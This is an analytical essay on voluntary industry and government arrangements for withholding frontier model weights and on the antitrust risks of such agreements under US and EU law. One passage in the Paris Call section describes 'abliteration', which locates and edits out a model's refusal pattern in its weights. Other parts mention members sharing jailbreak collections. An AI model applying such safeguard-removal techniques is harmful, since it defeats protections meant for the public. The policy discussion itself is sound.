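Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site, keeps a copy of the Forum's membership conditions. A member must publicly acknowledge AI safety risks and disclose how it evaluates and reduces them. It must review safety throughout a model's life and be able to delay or suspend a deployment. It must also support safety research and commit money and staff time for at least three years. Each member decides for itself when to hold a model back. Meta belongs to the Forum and publishes weights, so membership does not rule out open release.

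The Forum's most concrete achievement is an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025), the Forum spent about a year working out the scope with members' experts and lawyers. Members can share information with each other about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, threats from people trying to break into models or tamper with them, and "capabilities of concern". These capabilities are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon.

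The third category resembles the notification step in coordinated pausing, except that the Forum's members do not promise to hold back similar models after a warning. A member could learn that a competitor's model helps novices make a virus and publish the weights of an equivalent model the next day without breaking the agreement. Sharing is also voluntary, so a member can keep its own test results secret.

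The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (2026), a progress update from February, reports that members have used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also drawn on these exchanges to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. This is the Forum's own account of its success. The benefits go mainly to closed models, because a company can update their filters as soon as it hears of a new jailbreak.

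The Frontier Model Forum also tries to make its members' methods more consistent. It published an issue brief on thresholds for safety frameworks in February 2025 and another on reporting biological safety evaluations in March. Later that year it published longer technical reports on assessing capabilities, setting thresholds and choosing mitigations. The reports describe good practice but leave each company to pick its own threshold, and members' biological thresholds still differed in December 2025.

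Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, has blamed antitrust law for some of the members' caution. In testimony quoted by Just Security, he said US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. Evidence of distillation is scattered across many companies, so they would detect it better by sharing what they find. But members had to be "fairly conservative" even when discussing how to identify it, and they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

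This is a discouraging sign for a withholding agreement. The Forum's members all want to stop others from copying their models, and none would have to give up a product to do it. If their lawyers worry about discussing that, they will worry more about competitors deciding together what not to release. But the article, which was written by people who helped develop a legislative proposal to relax the law, concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also keep the companies apart.

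Companies can avoid part of the problem by talking to the government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 issue brief, describes how a developer might voluntarily brief an agency on a new capability or on early results from its own testers. An official who received such briefings from several developers would know which were close to a dangerous capability, without any of them having to tell a rival.

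### Partnership on AI

Partnership on AI is older than the Frontier Model Forum and has a much broader membership. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched it in 2016, and its partners include universities, charities and media organisations as well as companies. It develops recommendations with its partners but has no power to impose them.

Partnership on AI's early work on release dealt with research papers. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 had started an argument about whether AI researchers should publish everything. The partnership's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations, including that researchers discuss the possible harms of their work in the paper itself, that research managers consider those harms early in a project rather than just before publication, and that conferences consider a separate review for risky papers. These steps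 make people think about consequences but do not specify which results to withhold.

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) gives more specific recommendations for foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The developer first places its model in one of three classes: specialised models with a narrow purpose, advanced narrow or general-purpose models, and "paradigm-shifting or frontier" models. It then chooses a type of release: open access, restricted access through an interface, use only inside the developer's own products, or release for research. Each combination has its own list of recommended practices, and the organisation generally recommends more for models that are more capable or more widely available.

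A developer that wants to release a frontier model openly is advised to begin with staged release and restricted access, and to consider publishing the weights only once it is confident it can manage the risks. Of the recommendations and promises in this section, this comes closest to a shared norm on weights, because it gives every developer the same advice about the same class of model. But which models count as frontier depends on the state of the art. A 2023 frontier model would be unremarkable in 2026, so the advice no longer covers it, even if it has a dangerous ability.

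Partnership on AI added to the guidance in 2024 with *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which followed a workshop with the software-hosting company GitHub. The paper divides responsibility among the original developer, the people who adapt a model, the sites that host it and the companies that build applications on it. Hosting sites could support a withholding agreement by declining to carry a model that its developer should not have published.

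There is little evidence that the guidance has changed what companies release. In July 2024 Meta, one of the founding partners, published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B without a period of restricted access first, and called it the first frontier-level open model. Meta's releases in 2026 were closer to the advice. It offered Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model in July and published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October. That may be a coincidence, because a company can also make money by selling access before it gives the weights away. Partners are free to ignore the guidance because they never promised to follow it.

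### The US pre-release review

In May 2026 the US Department of Commerce announced agreements allowing its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate companies' models before public release and keep testing them afterwards, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump ordered officials to develop a wider framework for reviewing frontier models. They presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House in early August, and the companies agreed to it.

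The administration has not published the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, based on reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a risk to national security, though the source said officials had not clearly defined either phrase. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind the decision may be classified. A developer can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, during which the model stays in a high-security environment and even the developer's employees may have limited access to it.

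A secret threshold prevents developers from training their models to score just below it, but it would work badly in a joint agreement because members could not tell which weights they had promised to withhold.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, which is a strange gap because government review is most valuable when a release cannot be undone. Nolan notes that the omission could help companies trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles. Some open-weight developers instead fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

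The limit is 30 days, though Just Security cites earlier reports that officials had considered 90. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company that gave the government three months might lose customers to a rival that gave one. Several companies might therefore offer the longer period together when none would offer it alone.

Developers face no stated penalty for refusing a review. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, nevertheless calls the programme voluntary "in name only", because the government had already used export controls against Anthropic. It also argues that Trump has created the equivalent of a licensing system without clear authority from Congress. The Anthropic case shows that officials can put heavy pressure on a developer, but the same order would achieve much less against a company that had already published its weights.

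### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Both are members of the Frontier Model Forum, while Musk's SpaceX is not.

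*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. A committee of independent board members receives reports from the other three layers.

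These layers apply to frontier models in general, with no separate rule for open weights. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all publish weights, and the promise to monitor deployment is hard to apply to a model that strangers run on their own computers. An auditor could conclude that a company that publishes weights has given up a required control, or that the company only has to monitor the copies it runs itself, which would still allow open release. The second reading seems more likely, given who signed. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the accord, and he had said in August that Meta would publish the weights of a new model.

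*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies set at a meeting with the White House's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

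Because the minimums are "internal", six companies could each meet the January deadline with a different one, much as the Seoul signatories each chose their own threshold. A more promising clause commits the companies to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce a shared test for open-weight models, and perhaps later a shared threshold. The auditors could also become the outside assessors that an agreement on weights would need.

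The accord specifies no consequences for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". It creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Sacks thought the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei's description fits better for open weights, because the accord creates some of the means for checking a limit but does not set one.

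### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron, mentions open weights. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) names six governments and ten companies as signatories and invites others to join. A later list, in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

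The signatories promise to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Both steps would make it easier to agree on a threshold.

Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and build mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", a phrase that excludes downloaded weights.

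A separate clause deals with the removal of safeguards, including "abliteration", a technique that finds the pattern inside a model that leads it to refuse requests and edits the weights to suppress it, often without further training. The developers that signed, notably including Mistral and Hugging Face, acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development". They did not agree to test models with the safeguards removed, or to withhold a model that fails such a test.

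The most useful clause for a future limit may be a more general one, in which the signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Companies already have to obey the law, so the commitment adds something only where an authority recognises a standard without making it law. If developers wrote a common test for open-weight models and the British or French authorities recognised it, the signatories would arguably have promised in advance to follow it.

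The declaration contains no penalties. The French and Dutch governments' versions list verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version omits the word, and none of them creates a body to carry it out. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. Stanciuc also notes that it sets no shared risk limits. This is the larger problem for weights, because even a strict inspector would have no common limit to enforce.

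### How the arrangements overlap

Coverage is uneven among developers that publish weights, such as Meta, Mistral and Moonshot. Suppose each of these three has a model that, after some fine-tuning, could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the White House accord, so it could warn the other members, and its auditor should examine how it handled the risk. Mistral signed the Paris Call and should disclose what it knows about the danger. Moonshot does not belong to the Forum and signed neither document. Any of the three could publish the weights without breaching a threshold it had agreed with the others, though Meta would probably violate its own framework.

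The table compares the arrangements.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI | US pre-release review | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six large US developers | Companies, universities, charities and media organisations | Developers that volunteer | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Nine governments and nine companies on the later list |
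| What they promise | To keep safety reviews, with voluntary sharing of risk information | Nothing binding, as it offers recommendations | To give the government up to 30 days with a model | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Common evaluation methods, disclosure and shutdown mechanisms |
| Open weights | Allowed, with no special rule | Restricted release first for frontier models | Reportedly left out | No separate rule | Developers acknowledge the risk of removed safeguards |
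| After a breach | No penalty for declining to share | No penalty | No stated penalty, but possible government pressure | "Morally binding" only | No penalty |
| Common limit on weights | None | None, only advice to wait | None reported | None | None |

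## Whether antitrust law permits an agreement

Developers who signed a binding agreement to withhold model weights could well lose an antitrust case in a US court. No court has ruled on such an agreement, so this assessment relies on cases about football broadcasts, engineers' fees and dental X-rays. European law would give developers more room to argue that the agreement made people safer. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have been cautious even about discussing how to stop other companies copying their models, and promising one another not to release a product would be much riskier.

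### How a Sherman Act case works

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. The plaintiff must first prove an agreement between separate parties. An informal understanding is enough, but companies that merely copy each other have not made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), consumers complained that regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough for the lawsuit to proceed, because each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding.

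To get further, a plaintiff can point to private meetings, or to conduct that would make no sense for a company unless its rivals did the same. Withholding weights could look like such conduct. In the earlier example of two developers, each did worst when it withheld its weights and the other released. A plaintiff could argue that a developer who gave up a popular release must have been counting on its rivals to withhold too. The developer would then want to show a reason of its own, such as fear of liability or a safety framework it had adopted before any talks began.

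If there was an agreement, the court decides which legal test applies. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output typically fall under the per se rule, which makes them illegal whatever their justification. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which the court asks whether the agreement substantially harms competition, whether it also benefits competition, and whether the parties could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way. Evidence that a model could help an amateur make a virus would be irrelevant in a per se case, but the developers could at least present it under the rule of reason.

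The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring civil cases. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, which it generally reserves for secret cartels. Developers who announced their agreement would have more to fear from private plaintiffs, who receive three times their loss plus legal fees if they win. If an agreement made a million customers each overpay by $20 a month for a year, their loss would be $240 million and the award $720 million. Each member, however small, is liable for the whole sum and, since *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), cannot make the others contribute. A friendly administration in Washington would not remove this danger because, as Felstead points out, state attorneys general can sue even when federal officials choose not to.

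Private plaintiffs would have unusual difficulty showing a loss, because weights are usually free to download and someone who cannot get a free file has not overpaid for it. The stronger claims would probably come from hosting companies that lost a product they could have sold, and from customers who paid more for access because no rival host offered the same model. The federal government would not have to prove a loss to obtain an order ending the agreement.

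### Precedents on output and safety

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs US college sports, used to limit how many football games its members could show on television. It said the limit protected ticket sales. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court found that the plan restricted output and fixed prices, and said that courts ordinarily condemn such restraints under the per se rule. The Court instead applied the rule of reason, because teams cannot stage a competition without agreeing on some rules, but it still ruled against the NCAA.

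The NCAA avoided the per se rule because competitors in a sports league must cooperate to offer their product at all. Developers would struggle to use that reason, since they make and publish models without one another's consent. But the Court also recognised that judges may decline to apply the rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. This would help the developers more, because an agreement to withhold weights would be new to the courts.

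*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main obstacle to a safety defence. The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition generally produces better goods and services, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was bad for their industry.

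Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. This distinction is weaker than it seems, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. A better distinction is that the engineers banned bidding on every project, however simple, while a withholding agreement would apply only to models that failed a test, and members would still compete over everything else.

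In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a group of dentists agreed to refuse insurers' requests for X-rays, which the insurers wanted so they could check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists kept treating patients, much as developers would keep selling access, but they jointly withheld one thing that customers wanted. The Court declined to apply the per se rule but still found the agreement unlawful without requiring a detailed market study, because the dentists had stopped competing over what they offered and could show no benefit to competition.

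The dentists also argued that insurers who relied on X-rays alone would refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Court compared this to the engineers' argument and added that the evidence did not support the dentists' fears. This gives developers a narrow argument that their case is different, because they could present test results showing that a particular model helps people make weapons, whereas the dentists had only a general worry about bad decisions.

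A federal appeals court in Chicago went further in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983). It allowed the association, which had discouraged doctors from working with chiropractors, to raise patient care as a defence. The association had to show that its concern was genuine, objectively reasonable and its main motive, and that nothing less restrictive would have worked. It eventually lost, and in 1990 the appeals court noted that it had not shown that educating the public would fail. A plaintiff could similarly ask why developers could not instead remove the dangerous knowledge from the model or give the government time to test it.

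*Wilk* shows how a court could hear a safety defence, but it would not bind the Supreme Court or the federal courts in California, where several of the developers have their headquarters. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court again refused to exempt a restraint from the Sherman Act because it supposedly served an important social aim. Developers would therefore do better to describe safety as a benefit to their customers. They might argue that withholding a powerful hacking model protects the businesses that use their services. That argument would not cover everyone a virus might kill, but it would fit more easily within the rule of reason.

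### Whether keeping weights private restricts output

The choice between the two tests may depend on what counts as a developer's output. A pause in development plainly restricts output because the companies agree not to build or release a product. Under a withholding agreement, the product still reaches customers through an app or an API.

Developers could argue that the agreement restricts only one way of distributing a model, not their output of AI services, which is usually measured in tokens. It would not limit how many tokens they sell, how many customers they serve or what they charge. Courts usually apply the rule of reason when a manufacturer restricts how its own dealers distribute a product. But a customer who dislikes one manufacturer's restrictions can normally turn to another, and an agreement between competitors can remove that choice.

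Opponents could reply that weights are a separate product. A hospital that must keep records on its own machines cannot replace a download with an API, and a hosting company cannot sell access to a file it does not have. For these customers, the agreement cuts the supply of the model to zero. The football case supports this reply because the Court treated the cap on televised games as a limit on output even though fans could still buy tickets to the stadium.

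The number of tokens sold might also fall. Suppose a developer's own chips can serve 100 billion tokens a day, and outside hosts would have served another 300 billion if the weights were public. If the developer cannot obtain more chips, the agreement cuts the supply of that model by three quarters. If it can rent the chips that the hosts would have used, supply need not fall, though the price may rise because no other host competes with it. Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity after the release of Kimi K3 suggests that some developers could be unable to obtain enough chips.

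The opponents probably have the better argument that a withholding agreement restricts output in some sense, but that does not settle whether a court should apply the per se rule. An agreement that covered only models above a threshold for biological capability would remove few products, and its members would still compete on price, quality and capacity. A broad limit on hacking ability would be harder to defend because it would also cover strong programming models.

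Members could also reduce the agreement's effect on output by allowing one another to license weights to selected hosts with good security. Customers would still have a choice of suppliers, and the ban would cover only public downloads. But the weights could leak from any of these hosts, so the change that made the agreement easiest to defend in court would also make it somewhat less effective at protecting the weights.

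Developers might instead present the promise to withhold weights as part of a larger joint project, because courts are more lenient towards a restriction that supports useful cooperation than towards one that stands alone. If several companies shared the cost of a testing laboratory, for instance, they could reasonably agree not to publish each other's confidential results. A promise to withhold the weights of their own models would be harder to connect with the laboratory, because it could test those models without the promise.

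### Four designs and their legal risk

The legal risk depends heavily on how the developers reach and record their decisions.

| Design | What a plaintiff could show | Risk under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | Each developer set its own policy for its own reasons | Low |
| Parallel decisions after public statements | Developers made similar choices after one of them proposed a plan and others welcomed it | Uncertain, and higher if the statements are specific |
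| Separate contracts with a common auditor | Developers accepted the same rules, knowing that rivals had done so | Substantial, but with a fair argument for the rule of reason |
| Binding mutual contract | Developers promised each other to withhold weights | High, with a serious risk of per se treatment |

Developers that decide separately to withhold weights raise little antitrust concern, because they have made no agreement. This is so even if a developer refers to rivals' models, as DeepSeek does when it sorts its own into tiers, because a company may take account of products that anyone can examine. A plan that needs a rival's consent may be unlawful. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's charter, which says the company will "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that is close to building artificial general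 intelligence (AI that matches people at most valuable work). OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the rival would presumably require the rival's agreement, which might be an unlawful deal to restrict output.

Public statements are harder to classify. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. It asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas that showed films after his did. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court allowed the trial court to infer an agreement without proof that they had discussed it. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same invitation and that the plan would work only if all of them took part.

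An essay that proposed a common limit on weights could serve the same role as that letter. A court might infer an agreement if rivals publicly accepted the proposal and then withheld similar models, but it should be more reluctant if they only praised the author's concern for safety. The person who makes the proposal can face legal action even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, which published newspaper coupons, because its executives had described on a call with investors how the company would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC relied on its own statute, which covers unfair methods of competition and does not require an agreement.

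Developers have a better legal argument if they use a common auditor. However, in the auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, each developer's separate contract would still require it to stop work when a rival's model fails a test. Felstead considers this similar to a coordinated restriction, because one developer's failure reduces another's output. He also suggests that an independent auditor and objective tests could support a "colourable argument" for applying the rule of reason.

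Developers withholding weights could further weaken the connection between their contracts. Each contract could require a developer to withhold a model only if that model failed, so a rival's result would never stop a release. The auditor could keep each company's results from the others and charge each one separately. But if the contracts took effect only after every major developer had signed, a plaintiff would have good evidence that they were a single agreement. The first developer to sign would have no assurance that anyone would follow if the contracts took effect immediately.

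If the developers signed a binding mutual contract, a court would not have to infer that they had agreed. Their lawyers would have to persuade the court to judge the promise under the rule of reason, and then that its benefits were of a kind the law recognises. They might succeed on both points, particularly if the contract covered only biological weapons and expired after a short time, but few general counsel would want their company to be the first to test this in court.

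### Why effective terms are also evidence

An agreement is useful only if it gives each developer a reason to expect that the others will withhold. A plaintiff has to prove much the same thing, that the developers had an understanding they could rely on. Felstead observes that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defection make a pause work, but also establish that competitors had an agreement and what its terms were.

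Two developers might sign a contract to withhold any model that passes a certain biological test, tell each other about failed safety checks, admit the same inspectors, and pay $500 million if they break the agreement. A court would see from the common test exactly what they had agreed to. The notices about failed checks would show that they communicated about future products, which competitors normally keep secret. The inspections would show that each wanted to know whether the other was complying, and the penalty would make it hard for them to claim that they acted independently.

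Removing the common test, notices and inspections from an agreement would reduce the legal risk but make cheating easier. Without a common test, a developer could decide that its model was safe. Without notices or inspections, its rival might learn of a breach only when the weights appeared online. A developer that expected this would be less willing to withhold its own model.

A secret agreement would look much more like a traditional cartel if consumers discovered it, though it might be harder for them to discover. Secrecy would also prevent outside experts from checking whether the threshold had anything to do with safety. Making the agreement public would help developers show that they had a genuine safety purpose if the court applied the rule of reason, but it would not make an unlawful agreement lawful.

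Legal uncertainty may already have limited how AI developers test each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's models, but only on ones that were already public. Felstead suggests fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been the reason. Under a withholding agreement, inspectors would need to see a model before release, when its abilities and launch date were still commercially sensitive. An auditor who reported only "pass" or "fail" could limit what rivals learned, though this could make it harder for them to challenge a mistaken result.

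### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Some of these questions have arisen in *Buist v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over an alleged pact to slow AI. Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the complaint has a single count, under section 1. The plaintiffs want treble damages and an injunction, and hope to represent other paying subscribers nationwide.

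They describe Amodei's 12 September essay on pacing as the offer and the other three leaders' replies as acceptance. They quote Amodei's statement that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage" and Altman's remark two days later that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". According to Stan, they treat Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that they went ahead intentionally.

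The plaintiffs say the coordination began before the essay. They point to the July statement on pacing, signed by executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and to a working group of company representatives that had allegedly met regularly since that month. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. These meetings would be stronger evidence than anything in the public replies if they covered how fast each company would develop its models, but meetings only about safety tests would not prove an agreement about pace.

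The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object to a "shortcut" in which companies replace individual accountability with collective restraint. They do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns. Leaving out that claim is sensible because a sincere concern for safety may be no defence under *Professional Engineers*, and the plaintiffs avoid having to prove what the executives believed.

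The first weakness in the case is that the terms of the alleged agreement are unclear. A court would want to know what each company promised to do, and the public statements do not specify a rate of progress, a date or a model that anyone would delay. Altman made a specific promise about outside evaluators, but a company can admit evaluators without slowing down. The public evidence against SpaceXAI seems especially thin. Musk wrote three words of approval, and Levine does not list SpaceXAI among the companies that signed the July statement or the three that Lehane said were working together.

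The request for a waiver could also help the defendants, because a company that asks for permission to coordinate may be waiting for that permission before it starts. The plaintiffs argue that such a company is admitting it has already started, which is equally possible. Altman's remark is harder for OpenAI to explain, unless he meant only steps the company could take by itself.

Damages will also be difficult to prove. Subscription prices did not rise, so the plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge": customers paid the same price for a product that improved more slowly than it would have under full competition. Suppose a $20 subscription would have been worth $22 by the following spring if the companies had competed, but the agreement held its value at $20. Each customer would have lost $2 a month. To prove this, the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good the companies' models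 would have been without the agreement.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that the loss had begun. Levine reports that they acknowledge in their complaint that development takes months and that any effect on released products had not yet appeared. But they argue that the agreement had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release. Anthropic's decision in November to delay pre-training might help them show an effect, but they would still have to show that Anthropic delayed because of a promise to the other companies rather than on its own judgment.

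Another case suggests that subscribers' claims can fail early. ChatGPT users alleged that Microsoft weakened OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration. That case concerned a contract between a supplier and its customer, so it is little help in deciding whether the four developers agreed with one another.

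By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded to the complaint. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. The court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins. It had not yet certified a class or ruled on whether the alleged facts would amount to an agreement.

A similar lawsuit over weights would be easier in one respect, because a written threshold and a cancelled release would show what the developers had promised and when the promise took effect. But subscribers to closed models might be poor plaintiffs, because they would have to show that published weights would have made their access cheaper or better. A company that hosts open models could explain its loss much more simply.

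### Asking for a law together

Competitors have considerable freedom to lobby together under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named for two Supreme Court cases. *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) concerned a publicity campaign by railroads for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit joint attempts to persuade the government to pass or enforce laws, even when the aim is to harm competitors. It extended this protection to lobbying of executive officials in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965).

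Developers could therefore write a joint letter asking Congress to ban the publication of models above a biological threshold. They could also ask for an exemption from antitrust law. Companies have already requested one to coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The plaintiffs in *Buist* say they do not object to such requests.

Antitrust law allows competitors to jointly petition the government for a restriction, but that protection does not cover a restriction they agree to impose themselves in the meantime. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, DC, stopped accepting new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. They were free to campaign for better pay, but the Supreme Court held that their boycott violated antitrust law. Developers would face the same difficulty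 if they jointly withheld weights while waiting for Congress to act, even if the law they wanted would require it.

Competitors also cannot count on the antitrust protection for lobbying government when they write rules for a private body. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with people who would vote against a plastic alternative. Many governments routinely adopted the association's code, but the Supreme Court refused to treat the association as a government. Under that ruling, if closed-model developers used a body like the Frontier Model Forum to set a threshold that kept open-weight competitors out of the market, they could not excuse the damage by saying they had hoped regulators would adopt the threshold later.

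Joint lobbying can also be used as evidence. In *Pennington*, the Court said a trial judge may admit evidence of protected lobbying if it helps show the purpose and character of other conduct. The plaintiffs in *Buist* can therefore try to use Amodei's request for a waiver even though the request was lawful. Lawyers would want a joint proposal on weights to ask for public rules without stating what the companies will do in the meantime.

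### European competition law

Developers that offer models in Europe would also have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements between companies whose object or effect is to restrict competition, expressly including those that limit or control production or technical development. It can apply to companies based elsewhere, as the European Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp* (1988), which concerned foreign producers who coordinated the prices they charged European buyers. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for a violation.

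Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate in practice rather than face the risks of competition, but stop short of a full agreement. Public announcements can raise this concern. In 2016 fourteen container shipping companies changed how they announced price increases, without admitting wrongdoing, after the Commission raised concerns that the announcements helped them coordinate. Developers who announced one after another that they would withhold the same kind of model could face similar questions, although having a specific safety reason for each decision would help them.

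An agreement can breach Article 101 even if its purpose is good. In the *Beef Industry Development Society* case (2008), Irish meat processors had agreed to reduce excess capacity by paying some of them to close, which they said would rescue an industry in crisis. The Court of Justice held that the agreement had the object of restricting competition, so nobody needed to prove its effects. A broad withholding agreement could be treated the same way, while a narrow one that left developers free to sell access to their models would have a better chance of avoiding this.

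Unlike the Sherman Act, the treaty contains a written exception. Article 101(3) permits an agreement that restricts competition if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only the restrictions needed to achieve that benefit, and leave real competition in the market.

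The closest precedent is a 1999 decision on the trade association CECED, in which the European Commission exempted an agreement among washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. The agreement removed machines that some customers would have bought for their lower price. The Commission counted lower electricity bills as a benefit to buyers and reduced pollution as a benefit to society. It estimated the benefit to society at more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines.

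Developers could make a similar argument about an avoided attack. Suppose their agreement costs European customers €100 million a year in higher prices and lost choice. If it reduces the annual chance of an attack that would cost €50 billion by one percentage point, the expected benefit is €500 million a year. If it reduces the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the benefit is €50 million, less than the cost. Developers would have to estimate the chance of an event that may never have happened, whereas the manufacturers could measure how much electricity a washing machine used. The developers' estimate would also depend on whether a developer outside the agreement was about to publish an equivalent model.

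The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow it to count wider social benefits if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the customers the agreement harms. The guidelines discuss these benefits in a chapter on sustainability and do not mention AI safety. The overlap should still be easy to show if the agreement helps prevent a pandemic, since almost everyone who buys AI services in Europe would also be exposed to the virus. It would be less obvious if the agreement helps prevent an attack on a single hospital or bank.

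Developers would then have to explain why they needed an agreement. They could repeat the collective-action argument that each would lose customers by withholding alone. But if a developer had already announced that it would never publish such a model, the Commission could ask what its promise to the others added. It could also ask whether removing dangerous training data would work just as well. A limit that lasted longer than the danger, or covered models that posed none, would fail this condition.

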